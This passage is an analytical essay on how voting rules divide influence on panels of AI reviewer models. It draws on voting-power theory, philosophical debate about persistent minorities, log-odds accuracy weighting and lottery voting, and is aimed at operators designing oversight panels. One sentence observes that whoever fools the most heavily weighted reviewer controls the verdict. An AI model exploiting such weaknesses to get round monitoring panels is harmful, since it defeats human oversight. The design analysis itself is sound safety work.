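Penrose's relation between influence and success no longer holds for every judge. It predicts that the panel's decision will match A's vote 75% of the time, since A has an influence of 0.5. But A loses only when B and C both oppose it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5, so the decision matches A's vote 95% of the time. It matches C's vote 55% of the time (own calculation). The next section discusses the philosophical question of whether C therefore lacks power or merely holds unpopular views.

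No other monotone, neutral and resolute rule removes the inequality, because there are only four such rules for three reviewers. If one reviewer can win alone, every winning coalition must include that reviewer, who is therefore a dictator. If nobody can win alone, then any two reviewers can defeat the third, which is simple majority. The real influence of each reviewer is as follows (own calculation):

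| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A decides | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B decides | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C decides | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the reviewers' weights does not help. If the side with the larger total weight wins and ties never occur, every set of weights gives one of these four rules. As C's weight increases, its influence stays at 0.1 until C outweighs A and B together, then jumps to 1.

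Favoring refusal by requiring all three to approve does not equalize influence either. A is decisive when B and C both approve, which happens 25% of the time. B is also decisive 25% of the time, but C is decisive 45% of the time, when A and B both approve. C now has the most influence instead of the least. Of the 18 monotone rules for three reviewers under which at least one vote can matter, none gives all three the same real influence (own calculation).

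All three reviewers can have equal influence if the rule need not be monotone. For example, a panel could approve a proposal when one or three reviewers approve it, and refuse it when none or two do. This rule is neutral and resolute, and changing any single vote changes the verdict, so every reviewer has an influence of 1, however similar A and B are (own calculation). But a second approval turns an approved proposal into a refused one, so a reviewer who wants a proposal to pass may have to vote against it.

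The operator can keep simple majority and change the members instead. Since each reviewer's influence equals the rate at which the other two disagree, all three have equal influence exactly when every pair disagrees equally often, whether or not the reviewers are independent. The operator could therefore replace B with a model that disagrees with A and with C as often as A and C disagree with each other. The operator can check these rates from the voting record. If no suitable model exists, a lottery that sometimes lets C decide alone can also equalize influence.

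### Weights for groups of similar reviewers

On larger panels, weights can change reviewers' real influence, but the weights that best reflect their opinions may make that influence less equal. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, studied councils in which each delegate votes with the majority in their country. They looked for the weights that bring the council's tally closest to the popular vote. If countries vote independently of one another, the best weight for each is the average margin between the two sides in its popular vote.

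If citizens also vote independently, this margin grows with the square root of a country's population. If the citizens of each country share a common bias, it grows in proportion to the population. If all countries share the same bias, any choice of weights does about equally well, because their delegates nearly always agree.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier panel of nine, with five reviewers on one model, three on a second and one on a third. If all nine vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the average margins within the three groups are 1.875, 1.5 and 1. With these margins as weights, any two models can outvote the third. If the reviewers on each model always vote alike, the margins are 5, 3 and 1, and the first model decides every verdict (own calculation). Kirsch and Langner aim to represent all the voters accurately, and five identical reviewers do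 make up a majority of nine. An operator who regards them as one opinion repeated five times has a different goal and needs different weights.

### Two effective votes are not two voters

The impossibility theorem for panels of two does not apply to Kohli's panel, even though its nine judges are worth about two votes. Every monotone, neutral and resolute rule for two reviewers makes one of them a dictator, but the theorem concerns the number of reviewers who cast votes, and Kohli's panel has nine. The effective number of votes describes how much information those votes contain. Simple majority still gives all nine judges the same formal influence, and on a five-four split each of the five judges in the majority is decisive.

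The effective number of votes also does not show how equally the members share influence. In the example with A, B and C, the correlation between votes is 0.8 for A and B and zero for the other two pairs, so the average is 0.267. Kohli's formula, applied to votes instead of errors, gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.267), or 1.96 effective votes. The result would be the same if all three pairs had a correlation of 0.267, but every pair would then disagree 36.7% of the time, so each reviewer would have a real influence of 0.367, instead of 0.5 for A and B and 0.1 for C (own calculation).

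## The member who is always outvoted

A member who votes differently from the rest of a panel can have very little real influence, as reviewer C does on the panel with two similar members. Political philosophers disagree about whether such a member lacks power or just keeps losing. The answer affects what political equality requires and what a measure of influence should count.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, each with one vote. The electorate votes repeatedly on white supremacy, with every white voter always in favor and every black voter always against, so the black voters are a persistent minority. They clearly have a grievance, but the usual measures of influence do not capture it. All voters have the same Banzhaf index because the rule is simple majority. They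 also all have zero real influence, because no single voter could overturn such a large majority.

### Power or luck

One response is that the black voters are unlucky rather than less powerful. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished people who do well by exercising power from people who benefit from what others do. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, called the second kind of benefit "systematic luck" when it lasts. On this view, a white voter has no more control over the result than a black voter, and simply wants what most other people want.

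This view separates influence from success, the probability that the outcome matches a member's vote. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, likewise treat success and decisiveness as separate measures, each of which depends on both the voting rule and the voters' behavior. Penrose's relation, which would give members with equal influence equal success, fails in the divided electorate, where everyone's influence is 0 but a white voter's success is 1 and a black voter's is 0.

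Arash Abizadeh, a political philosopher at McGill University, argues that the luck view overlooks what he calls the power of numbers. People who live among others disposed to act with them can get what they want on many issues, even if they do not control those others. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he concludes that majority rule can violate political equality, and that equality sometimes requires unequal procedures such as federalism.

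Abizadeh limits this conclusion to minorities whose members share a social position that shapes their preferences, such as a language, race, class or region. Otherwise, equality would require extra votes for libertarians or Bolsheviks just because few people agree with them.

### Contributing without being decisive

Abizadeh's argument relies on the idea that a vote can help cause an outcome without being decisive. Abizadeh's blog post *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* compares voters in a lopsided vote to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither shot made a difference, because the other would have killed the victim anyway, but each assassin still helped cause the death.

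Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives an example closer to voting. Three assassins push a car off a cliff with the victim inside, though any two of them would have been strong enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary part of two of the three sufficient pairs. Abizadeh therefore counts each push as a partial cause.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, turn this idea into a measure of voting power. When all votes count equally, each member gets a score for each voting pattern:

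- 0 if the member is on the losing side
- 1 if the member is decisive
- Otherwise, the average of the member's scores in the patterns that result from switching one winning vote, including the member's own

Suppose a panel of three votes yes unanimously. Nobody is decisive, because the proposal would still pass by two votes to one if any one member switched. If member 2 or member 3 switches, member 1 is in the winning pair and becomes decisive, which scores 1. If member 1 switches, member 1 is on the losing side and scores 0. Member 1's score is the average of these three cases, (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and the other two members have the same score.

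The measure is recursive because the score for one pattern depends on the scores for others. On larger panels, the calculation may take several steps to reach patterns in which the member has lost or become decisive. Abizadeh and Vetta also interpret the measure as a random walk, which starts from the actual votes and switches randomly chosen winning votes one at a time until only a bare majority remains. A member's score is the chance of still being in that majority. If m votes are needed to win and k members vote for the winning side, each of those k members scores m/k (own calculation). On a panel of five, each winner scores 1 if the winning side has three members, 3/4 if it has four and 3/5 if it has five.

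A member's power is the average of these scores over all voting patterns, weighted by how likely each pattern is. If three members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, each has a power of 2/3 by this measure, compared with an influence of 1/2 and a success of 3/4 (own calculation).

Partial contribution differs from success. Luxembourg could never be decisive in the early Council of Ministers, so its partial contribution would always be zero, even when it was on the winning side.

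In the divided electorate, 1,500,001 votes are enough to win and 2,000,001 people vote for the winning side. Each white voter therefore scores 0.75 and each black voter scores 0 (own calculation). Abizadeh attributes this inequality to the power of numbers.

### What would happen if one voter switched

Ingham and Kolodny accept partial contribution for the sake of argument, but deny that it makes the white voters more powerful. A voter's power depends on what they would achieve with each vote open to them, including the one they will not cast. A white voter contributes 0.75 by voting yes and nothing by voting no. A black voter contributes nothing by voting no but would contribute almost exactly 0.75 by voting yes, so the two voters have practically the same options.

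This comparison keeps everyone else's vote the same. To restore the inequality, we would have to assume that a white voter could have voted no only if the social causes of white opinion had been different. In that case, the other white voters would also have voted no, and this voter would still have won. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it starts from a different action and infers a different history.

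Ingham and Kolodny illustrate the problem with a man called Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers and seldom comes on other days. Jones has no power over the weather, because on a day when rain is coming, it will come whether or not he prays. But backtracking implies that he does. If he had not prayed, it would have been because the forecast was dry, and so it probably would not have rained.

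Ingham and Kolodny give a similar example about voting. A boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. If backtracking is allowed, each worker has the power, together with the others, to get the union approved. If she had voted for it, the boss would presumably never have made the threat, and her colleagues would have voted for it too. Ingham and Kolodny say it would be "a cruel joke" for the boss to tell her she has this power.

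Even if backtracking is legitimate, it may not produce the result Abizadeh needs. Perhaps a white voter would have voted no only after conversations with a colleague about racial justice. In that case, the other white voters would still have voted yes, and this voter would have lost. Backtracking also makes it harder to exclude the Bolsheviks. If they all follow their party leaders and everyone else votes against whatever those leaders recommend, a Bolshevik who had voted differently would still have lost.

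Keeping other votes fixed is a mistake when one vote causes others. Beisbart and Bovens (2009) argue in *How to make a difference* that "had the vote been different" can have several meanings, and they prefer one that follows causal connections. Bovens and Beisbart (2011) use this meaning in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* to build a measure that includes opinion leaders' effect on other people's votes. This measure would not help Abizadeh here, because the power of numbers is supposed to exist even when voters have no effect on each other.

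### A minority voter with more power

In another of Ingham and Kolodny's examples, a member of the minority has more power than a member of the majority. Voter 1 is in the minority, and voters 2 to 5 are in the majority. With probability p, voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1, and the three defeat voters 4 and 5. Otherwise, the other four outvote voter 1. Since p is greater than 0 but less than 1/2, voter 1 usually loses and voter 5 usually wins.

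Yet voter 1 is decisive with probability p and voter 5 is never decisive. Whenever voter 5 wins, the vote is four to one, so no single switch would change the result. When voter 5 loses by three votes to two, switching sides would only make the majority four to one.

Voter 1 can also have more power when partial contributions count. Suppose voter 1 supports a proposal (the case where voter 1 opposes it is a mirror image). If the other votes stay fixed, the expected contributions are:

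| Vote | Voter 1 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| For the proposal | p | 3p/4 |
| Against the proposal | p + 3(1 − p)/5 | 3(1 − p)/4 |

If voter 1 voted against the proposal, that vote would be decisive if voters 2 and 3 supported it, and voter 1 would otherwise be one of five winners. Voter 5 can only be one of four winners.

A vote for the proposal always contributes more if it comes from voter 1. A vote against it contributes more from voter 1 when p > 3(1 − p)/20, which simplifies to p > 3/23, or about 0.13. The derivation is correct, although the paper's appendix gives the score for one of four winners as 4/5 instead of 3/4. With 4/5, the threshold would be 1/6.

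Ingham and Kolodny get this threshold by comparing the voters' options one by one, but Abizadeh and Vetta's formula averages over the voting patterns that actually occur. It gives voter 1 a power of p and voter 5 a power of 3(1 − p)/4, so voter 1 has more power than voter 5 only if p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Between 0.13 and 0.43, the two methods rank these voters in opposite orders (own calculation).

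At p = 0.2, for example, the formula gives voter 1 a power of 0.2 and voter 5 a power of 0.6. Under Ingham and Kolodny's method, voter 1 could contribute 0.2 by voting for the proposal and 0.68 by voting against it, compared with 0.15 and 0.6 for voter 5. Much of voter 1's power is therefore the ability to help a side it opposes. Counting that ability makes sense if power means being able to get whatever one might want, but the ability is of little use to a voter whose aims are settled.

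The formula needs no backtracking if it measures only how much members' actual votes contribute. But then it describes what members did, whereas Abizadeh's claim about power concerns what they were able to do.

### Abizadeh's defense

Abizadeh's 2025 paper thanks Ingham and Kolodny for their comments. It does not discuss their article, but it defends the idea that people can have power because others share their preferences. In one example, a government keeps business taxes low because it fears that business owners will leave. One owner could not leave at any tax rate because of family responsibilities. This owner's preferences have no effect on the government, but Abizadeh argues that the owner still has power because the outcome would change if those preferences changed. For example, if the economy came to depend on skilled workers, all the owners would want higher taxes to pay for education,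 and the government would raise them.

Abizadeh contrasts this with a person who benefits from a reliable supply of clean water. The supply would stay the same if that person came to prefer kombucha, so the person benefits without having power.

This test gives a better answer in the union example. If the workers want a union and cannot get one, the outcome does not follow their preferences, so they lack the power to get one. But the test does not answer the main objection. If only the immobile owner's preferences changed, taxes would stay low. They rise in Abizadeh's example because a change in the economy alters every owner's preferences at once, the kind of change Ingham and Kolodny say we should not imagine. Abizadeh could exclude Jones because power over other people's decisions is different from power over the weather, but that would not explain why a shared cause should give the business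 owner power.

### What a persistent minority can object to

A persistent minority may have other grounds for complaint even if Ingham and Kolodny are right. They suggest that black voters could object to never getting what they want, to the oppressive policies that result, or to the greater power of white voters as a group. The last objection does not require any individual white voter to have more power than any individual black voter.

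Ingham and Kolodny also doubt that democracy requires equal real power. Suppose three voters always vote alike, and then one starts voting independently while the other two still vote together. By the recursive measure, the independent voter's power falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the power of each of the other two rises to 5/6 (own calculation). Ingham and Kolodny score unanimous votes lower but rank the voters in the same order. If equality required equal real power, voters would have a reason not to think for themselves.

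Scholars also disagree about the remedy. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that frequent referendums can solve the problem without federalism or other limits on majority rule. People have several identities, so those in the minority on one issue will often be in the majority on another. This would not help in Ingham and Kolodny's electorate, where the same question divides people the same way every time.

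### Equalizing one quantity at a time

Whichever side is right about the word "power", success, decisiveness and partial contribution are three different quantities, and a rule can equalize one without equalizing the others. Suppose voter 1 always disagrees with the other four members of a panel, and each side supports half of all proposals. The table compares simple majority with a rule that requires unanimous approval (own calculation):

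| Quantity | Majority: voter 1 | Majority: each other voter | Unanimity: voter 1 | Unanimity: each other voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Decisiveness | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Partial contribution | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Voter 1 always votes against the other four members, so it always loses under simple majority. Members are equally decisive under this rule only because no single vote ever changes the result. If approval must be unanimous, the panel refuses every proposal, so each member gets their way half the time. But only voter 1 is ever decisive. Its vote blocks the proposal when it refuses alone, but when the other four refuse, any three of them could switch without changing the verdict.

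Equal success, meaning that everyone gets their way equally often, may be a reasonable goal for citizens, and rules that favor those who lost earlier votes can help achieve it. There is less reason to pursue it on a review panel, because a reviewer that is usually wrong ought to lose.

Partial contribution works better than decisiveness for tracing responsibility for a mistake. If nine reviewers decide by simple majority and unanimously approve a harmful action, none is decisive, so counting decisive votes would assign responsibility to nobody. The recursive measure gives each reviewer a contribution of 5/9 (own calculation).

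## Weighting reviewers by accuracy

Equal influence can make a panel less accurate when some reviewers are more accurate than others. The loss depends on how much the reviewers differ, and many panels lose no accuracy.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose each reviewer i judges a proposal correctly with probability p(i), independently of the others. Suppose also that approval and refusal are equally likely to be right, and that both kinds of error do equal harm. The most accurate rule then gives each reviewer a weight of

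w(i) = log[p(i) / (1 − p(i))]

and adopts the verdict with the larger total weight. The fraction is the reviewer's odds of being right. An accuracy of 0.9 means odds of 9 and a weight of 2.20, using natural logarithms. An accuracy of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41.

If approval is right, the probability of a given pattern of votes is the product of p(i) for everyone who approved and 1 − p(i) for everyone who refused. If refusal is right, the two factors are swapped. The ratio of the first probability to the second is the product of the approvers' odds divided by the product of the refusers' odds. Approval is the better verdict when this ratio is above 1, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums of weights.

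Nitzan and Paroush (1982) brought the rule into economics in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Lloyd Shapley, who helped devise the Shapley-Shubik index, proved it independently in 1979. Shapley and Grofman (1984) acknowledge in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory had already found the same mathematics.

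A reviewer with an accuracy below 1/2 gets a negative weight, so its approval counts as a refusal. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. But a negative weight makes the rule non-monotone, and most operators would rather replace such a reviewer.

### Two panels of three

Suppose three independent reviewers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. When the two weaker ones agree against the first, their combined odds of being right are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, well below the first reviewer's odds of 9. The best rule therefore follows the first reviewer alone and is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the panel is right only when at least two reviewers are. All three are right with probability 0.324, the first and one other with probability 0.432, and only the two weaker ones with probability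 0.036. The total is 0.792, so equal voting lowers accuracy by almost 11 percentage points (own calculation).

Now suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The two weaker reviewers have combined odds of 4 × 4 = 16, which exceeds the strongest reviewer's 9, so they should prevail when they agree. The best rule is therefore simple majority, with an accuracy of 0.576 + 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.928. Equal votes lose no accuracy here, and the panel is more accurate than its best member (own calculation).

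The best rule changes when the weaker reviewers reach 75%, because their odds are then 3 each, and 3 × 3 = 9, the odds of the reviewer at 90%. The same threshold applies to any larger odd panel with one reviewer at 90% and all the others equally accurate (own calculation). *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which the log-odds rule and simple majority coincide. On an odd panel, they coincide if the weakest possible majority has at least as much weight as the strongest possible minority.

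### Compromises on larger panels

A panel of three offers no compromise, because its only monotone, neutral and resolute rules are simple majority and dictatorship. Larger panels do. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The log-odds rule lets the two best decide when they agree, and otherwise follows the majority of the other three. The table adds the Banzhaf indices and a panel that drops two of the weaker members (own calculation for both):

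| Rule | Accuracy | Index, 0.9 members | Index, 0.6 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.9 member decides | 0.900 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Simple majority of five | 0.877 | 3/8 each | 3/8 each |
| Simple majority of the best three | 0.918 | 1/2 each | 1/2, 0 and 0 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.927 | 1/2 each | 1/4 each |

Dropping two members recovers most of the lost accuracy and keeps influence equal among the rest. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, prove that the best equal-vote panel always consists of the most accurate candidates, so an operator who knows the accuracies can find it by removing the least accurate candidates one at a time.

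The drawback of giving weak reviewers less weight is that their votes help show how certain a verdict is. Li compared full panels with panels of the three or five most accurate reviewers on four benchmarks, using half of the labeled cases to adjust the panels' probabilities. Dropping weak reviewers could improve raw accuracy, but after this adjustment the full panels gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks. An operator needs good probabilities to decide which cases are uncertain enough to send to a human.

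A reviewer's log-odds weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the other members. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, the accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule follows the third member alone. If the first member improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule, and the second member's influence rises from 0 to 1/2 although its accuracy and weight are unchanged.

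### Unequal risks

Few review panels meet the assumption that approval and refusal are equally likely to be right and equally harmful when wrong. Shapley and Grofman note that dropping this assumption changes only the total weight needed for approval, not the reviewers' individual weights.

Suppose 1% of proposals are dangerous, and approving one does c times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. If each approval counts as +w(i) and each refusal as −w(i), the panel should approve when the sum exceeds log(c/99). With three reviewers who are each 90% accurate, the sum can be 6.59, 2.20, −2.20 or −6.59. If c is 99, the threshold is 0 and the best rule is a simple majority. If c is 10,000, the threshold is 4.62 and all three must approve. If c is 1, the threshold is −4.60 and one approval is enough (own calculation). Changing c changes only the threshold, so equally accurate reviewers keep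 equal influence at every level of risk.

### Tests on language models

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the rule to questions with K possible answers, giving each model a weight of log[(K − 1)p / (1 − p)]. With two answers, this is the ordinary log-odds weight. They also prove that the weighted vote is more accurate than every individual model unless one model has at least as much weight as all the others combined.

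They simulated four models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 10,000 two-answer questions. Voting with optimal weights was 91.4% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the best model alone and 85.1% for equal votes with ties broken at random. The optimal weights in effect give the best model a casting vote, like the chair of the earlier panel of four, and the whole gain over equal votes comes from letting that model settle two-two splits (own calculation).

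Real models gained less. Ai and colleagues combined GPT-4o with three smaller models and estimated their accuracies from how often they agreed, without using the correct answers:

| Task | Estimated weights | Equal votes | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better AI response | 73.7% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 90.4% | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a health program | 85.8% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

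Across three tasks and 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, this method beat equal votes in 47 of 48 cases. The best single model still did better than this method on the exam questions, but an operator would need labeled cases to identify that model.

Weighting votes by accuracy helps more when the voters differ more in accuracy. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared equal and accuracy-weighted voting in 60 test settings. Weighting gained an average of 4.4 percentage points in the seven settings where accuracies varied most and 1.1 points in the other 53. These figures are optimistic because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

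In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) avoided this problem by choosing weights on 40% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Ali tested all 45 pairs of ten models on 3,000 science questions, with each model answering every question 24 times. Weighting both models equally lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 points compared with using the better model alone, while weights chosen for each pair raised it by 0.51 points.

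### Computing each model's influence

The operator of a weighted panel needs to calculate each reviewer's influence, because it cannot be read from the weights alone. Checking every combination of votes soon becomes impractical as the panel grows. On a panel of 30, calculating one reviewer's influence this way means checking more than 500 million combinations of the other 29 votes.

A standard shortcut counts groups of voters by their total weight. For the panel of five above, whole-number weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 give the same rule as the log-odds weights, and five of the nine votes are enough to win. To find the influence of a member with one vote, multiply together a factor of (1 + t^w) for each other member, where w is that member's number of votes:

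(1 + t³)² × (1 + t)².

The coefficient of t^k is the number of ways the others can cast exactly k votes for approval. The member is decisive when the others cast exactly four, and the coefficient of t^4 is 4. Since the others can vote in 16 ways, the member's Banzhaf index is 4/16 = 1/4 (own calculation).

Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, compute a different quantity with similar tools. They study ensembles, which are sets of classifiers that vote on an answer, with the most popular answer winning and ties broken at random. For each test question with two possible answers, they score every group of classifiers:

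- 1 if most of the group is right
- 1/2 if the group is tied
- 0 if most of the group is wrong, or the group is empty

A classifier's Banzhaf value is the average change in this score when the classifier joins a group, across all possible groups of the other classifiers. The Shapley value averages the same changes using the weights from the Shapley-Shubik index.

The calculation is fast because it depends only on how many classifiers give each answer to a question. A classifier that joins a non-empty group can change the group's score only by making or breaking a tie, which changes it by 1/2. If r of n classifiers are right, counting these cases gives a Banzhaf value of [C(n, r) + 1] / 2^n for each one that is right and −[C(n, r) − 1] / 2^n for each one that is wrong. With two right and one wrong, each right classifier has a value of 1/2 and the wrong one has a value of −1/4 (own calculation).

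With two possible answers, the running time is proportional to the number of classifiers times the number of test questions. With more answers, wrong votes can split among the wrong answers in many ways, so Sarpe and colleagues count the groups with polynomials like the one above. The running time still grows as a power of the number of classifiers instead of doubling with each added classifier.

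The experiments used ensembles of 30, 50 and 150 classifiers. On the largest two-answer datasets, the paper's algorithms finished in under a second, while sampling methods took up to hundreds or thousands of seconds. Computing Shapley values for questions with more than two answers took much longer on the largest ensemble.

The values were also useful for choosing which members to keep. Sarpe and colleagues treated 22 prompts for an image-recognition model as voters, ranked them by these values, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. The best selections had at most 17 prompts, and this ranking did at least as well as ranking by individual accuracy.

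### Influence and contribution to accuracy

These values measure a model's contribution to accuracy, not its influence on the verdict. Only the contribution can be negative, since a wrong vote can be just as decisive as a right one. Measuring contribution also requires the correct answers, whereas influence can be measured from the voting record alone.

The panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 shows how far the two can differ under simple majority (own calculation):

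| Quantity | 0.9 reviewer | Each 0.6 reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal influence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real influence | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Banzhaf value for accuracy | 0.348 | 0.123 |
| Shapley value for accuracy | 0.414 | 0.189 |

The reviewers have nearly equal real influence, but the first contributes almost three times as much to accuracy as either of the others, as measured by the Banzhaf value. The Shapley values add up to 0.792, the accuracy of the whole panel.

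The weaker reviewers' Banzhaf values are positive only because an empty group scores 0. If it scored 1/2, as a coin toss would, each weaker reviewer's Banzhaf value would be −0.002, but its Shapley value would still be positive, at 0.022 (own calculation). The empty group's score hardly affects Banzhaf values in an ensemble of 50, but it matters a great deal on a panel of three.

### The case for equal votes

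One argument for equal votes is that estimates of accuracy are noisy. In a test of 20 cases, a reviewer that is right 80% of the time has about a 20% chance of scoring 70% or less (own calculation). A reviewer with a perfect score would also get an infinite weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) avoids this by assuming beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely. A reviewer that is right in k of m cases then gets a weight of log[(k + 1) / (m − k + 1)], so ten out of ten gives 2.40.

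Berend and Kontorovich also prove that no way of using estimated accuracies is best for every panel. In simulations with five experts, they compared log-odds weights with a cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus 1/2. The log-odds weights did better than the cruder weight once there were about 13 test cases per expert in one experiment and about 60 in another. In the first experiment, the estimated weights generally did at least as well as simple majority.

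Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, studies judges who rate items on a scale, and estimates their reliability from the ratings alone. Compared with perfect weights, weights estimated from N items lose accuracy in proportion to 1/N, while the plain average loses a fixed amount. The estimated weights are therefore more accurate than the plain average once N is large enough, and they need fewer items when the judges differ more. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that weighted judging matched or beat unweighted judging at every number of judges and comparisons tested. The gains were largest when there were few judges or few comparisons.

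Noise is therefore well documented, but it supports cautious weights better than equal ones. Shared errors are a more serious problem, and the weights Kohli based on shared errors helped on two datasets but hurt on a third. If reviewers share errors only within groups, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each group as one voter and weighting it by the group's accuracy. Five copies of a model that always agree would then together have the weight of one reviewer.

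A second argument, that weights go out of date when a provider updates a model, is plausible but lacks comparable evidence. Liu and Etesami's method keeps learning weights from feedback, but it assumes that each model's accuracy is fixed. Out-of-date weights may also do less harm than expected. On the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first reviewer's accuracy would have to fall below 0.69 before equal votes were better than following that reviewer alone (own calculation). A targeted attack is more dangerous, because anyone who can fool the first reviewer controls the verdict, however accurate that reviewer was in testing.

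Accuracy on one kind of task can also be a poor guide to accuracy on another, and Ali provides direct evidence of this. Gemma-4-31B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3.6-27B on two sets of science questions, but on 98 digital forensics questions it scored 22.4% against Qwen's 31.1%. The best weights for the pair also varied. Equal weights were best on the larger science set, while on the smaller one, giving the second model any weight made the results worse. On the forensics questions, Gemma's answers helped only when they had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight of Qwen's, and that gain came from two questions.

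This result suggests that ordinary test scores may be a poor measure of how well a reviewer judges rare, severe actions, although Ali did not test any. For example, if 1% of proposals are dangerous, a reviewer that approves everything is 99% accurate and gets a weight of 4.60. A reviewer that catches 90% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones is 97.9% accurate and gets a weight of 3.85 (own calculation).

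An operator can correct this by measuring accuracy on dangerous proposals separately, but real traffic contains few of them. A sample of 1,000 proposals would contain about ten, and a reviewer that caught nine of those could have a true detection rate from about 56% to nearly 100% (own calculation, 95% confidence interval). Artificial attacks can supply more cases, but the less they resemble real attacks, the less reliable the resulting weights will be.

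## Deciding by lot

An operator who distrusts estimates of the reviewers' accuracy can equalize influence by lot, which requires no such estimates. The panel collects every vote, draws one at random and adopts it as the verdict. Each reviewer then has the same influence, even if some of them are similar, but the panel loses most of the accuracy gained from having several reviewers.

### Lottery voting

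Under lottery voting, if a of a panel's n members approve a proposal, the panel approves it with probability a/n. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends this method as an alternative to majority rule. The name comes from Amar (1984), who proposed the method only for electing representatives. Lottery voting is anonymous in terms of probabilities because the probability of approval depends only on how many members approve. It is also neutral in those terms because reversing every vote changes the probability to 1 − a/n. The method always gives a verdict, even when the panel has an even number of members.

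Saunders distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Democracy requires a group's decisions to respond to its members' expressed wishes. Political equality requires each member to have "an equal (chance of) influence" over those decisions. Majority rule requires the option with the most votes to win. Lottery voting satisfies democracy and political equality without majority rule, so the first two, even together, do not entail the third.

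On this view, majority rule can violate political equality. If five of nine voters always vote together, the other four have no influence. Under lottery voting, each of the nine has the same chance of deciding, so the four win 4/9 of the decisions on average. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) likewise argues that a majority can make a minority's votes irrelevant under any method that uses chance only to break ties.

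Tossing a coin between the options would also be impartial, but the result would not depend on how many people support each one. Saunders imagines a society in which three quarters of the people care only about cost and one quarter will pay for beauty. They face four decisions, each between a cheaper option and a more beautiful one. Under majority rule, the cheaper option wins all four. On average, the smaller group gets its way in two decisions with coin tosses, which is more than its share, and in one with lottery voting.

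Lottery voting satisfies fewer people overall than majority rule. If the same five people oppose the same three in eight decisions, majority rule satisfies five people each time, for a total of 5 × 8 = 40 over the eight decisions. Under lottery voting, the five win five decisions and the three win three on average, for an average total of 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 34.

Saunders recommends lottery voting mainly where a persistent minority would otherwise always lose, the groups have conflicting interests and no option is terrible. It is poorly suited to questions of fact, which excludes much of a review panel's work. For example, whether a command will delete a customer's data is a question of fact, and a wrong answer can do lasting harm.

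### What the draw costs

A reviewer's vote decides the verdict exactly when the panel draws it, so each reviewer on a panel of n has an influence of 1/n, regardless of how the votes are correlated. On a panel of nine, even a reviewer who always votes against the other eight has an influence of 1/9.

Exactly one reviewer decides each time, so the members' influences always add up to 1. Under simple majority, all five members on the winning side of a five-four split are decisive, so the influences can add up to more than 1. If nine reviewers vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, each has an influence of 0.273 by majority and 0.111 by lot (own calculation).

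When votes are lopsided, each reviewer has more influence by lot than under simple majority. If each reviewer approves 90% of proposals, influence falls to about 0.005 under simple majority but stays at 0.111 by lot. On average, Kohli's nine judges were each decisive on at most 10.9% of items, slightly below the 11.1% expected by lot.

Giving reviewers more influence does not necessarily improve their verdicts. Suppose nine independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time. A single vote drawn at random is then right 80% of the time, while the majority, which needs at least five correct votes, is right 98% of the time. Drawing a vote therefore produces about ten times as many errors as taking the majority (own calculation).

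When judges share errors, a majority vote has less of an advantage over a lottery. Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and their panel 72.0%, so drawing one judge at random to decide would have lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average.

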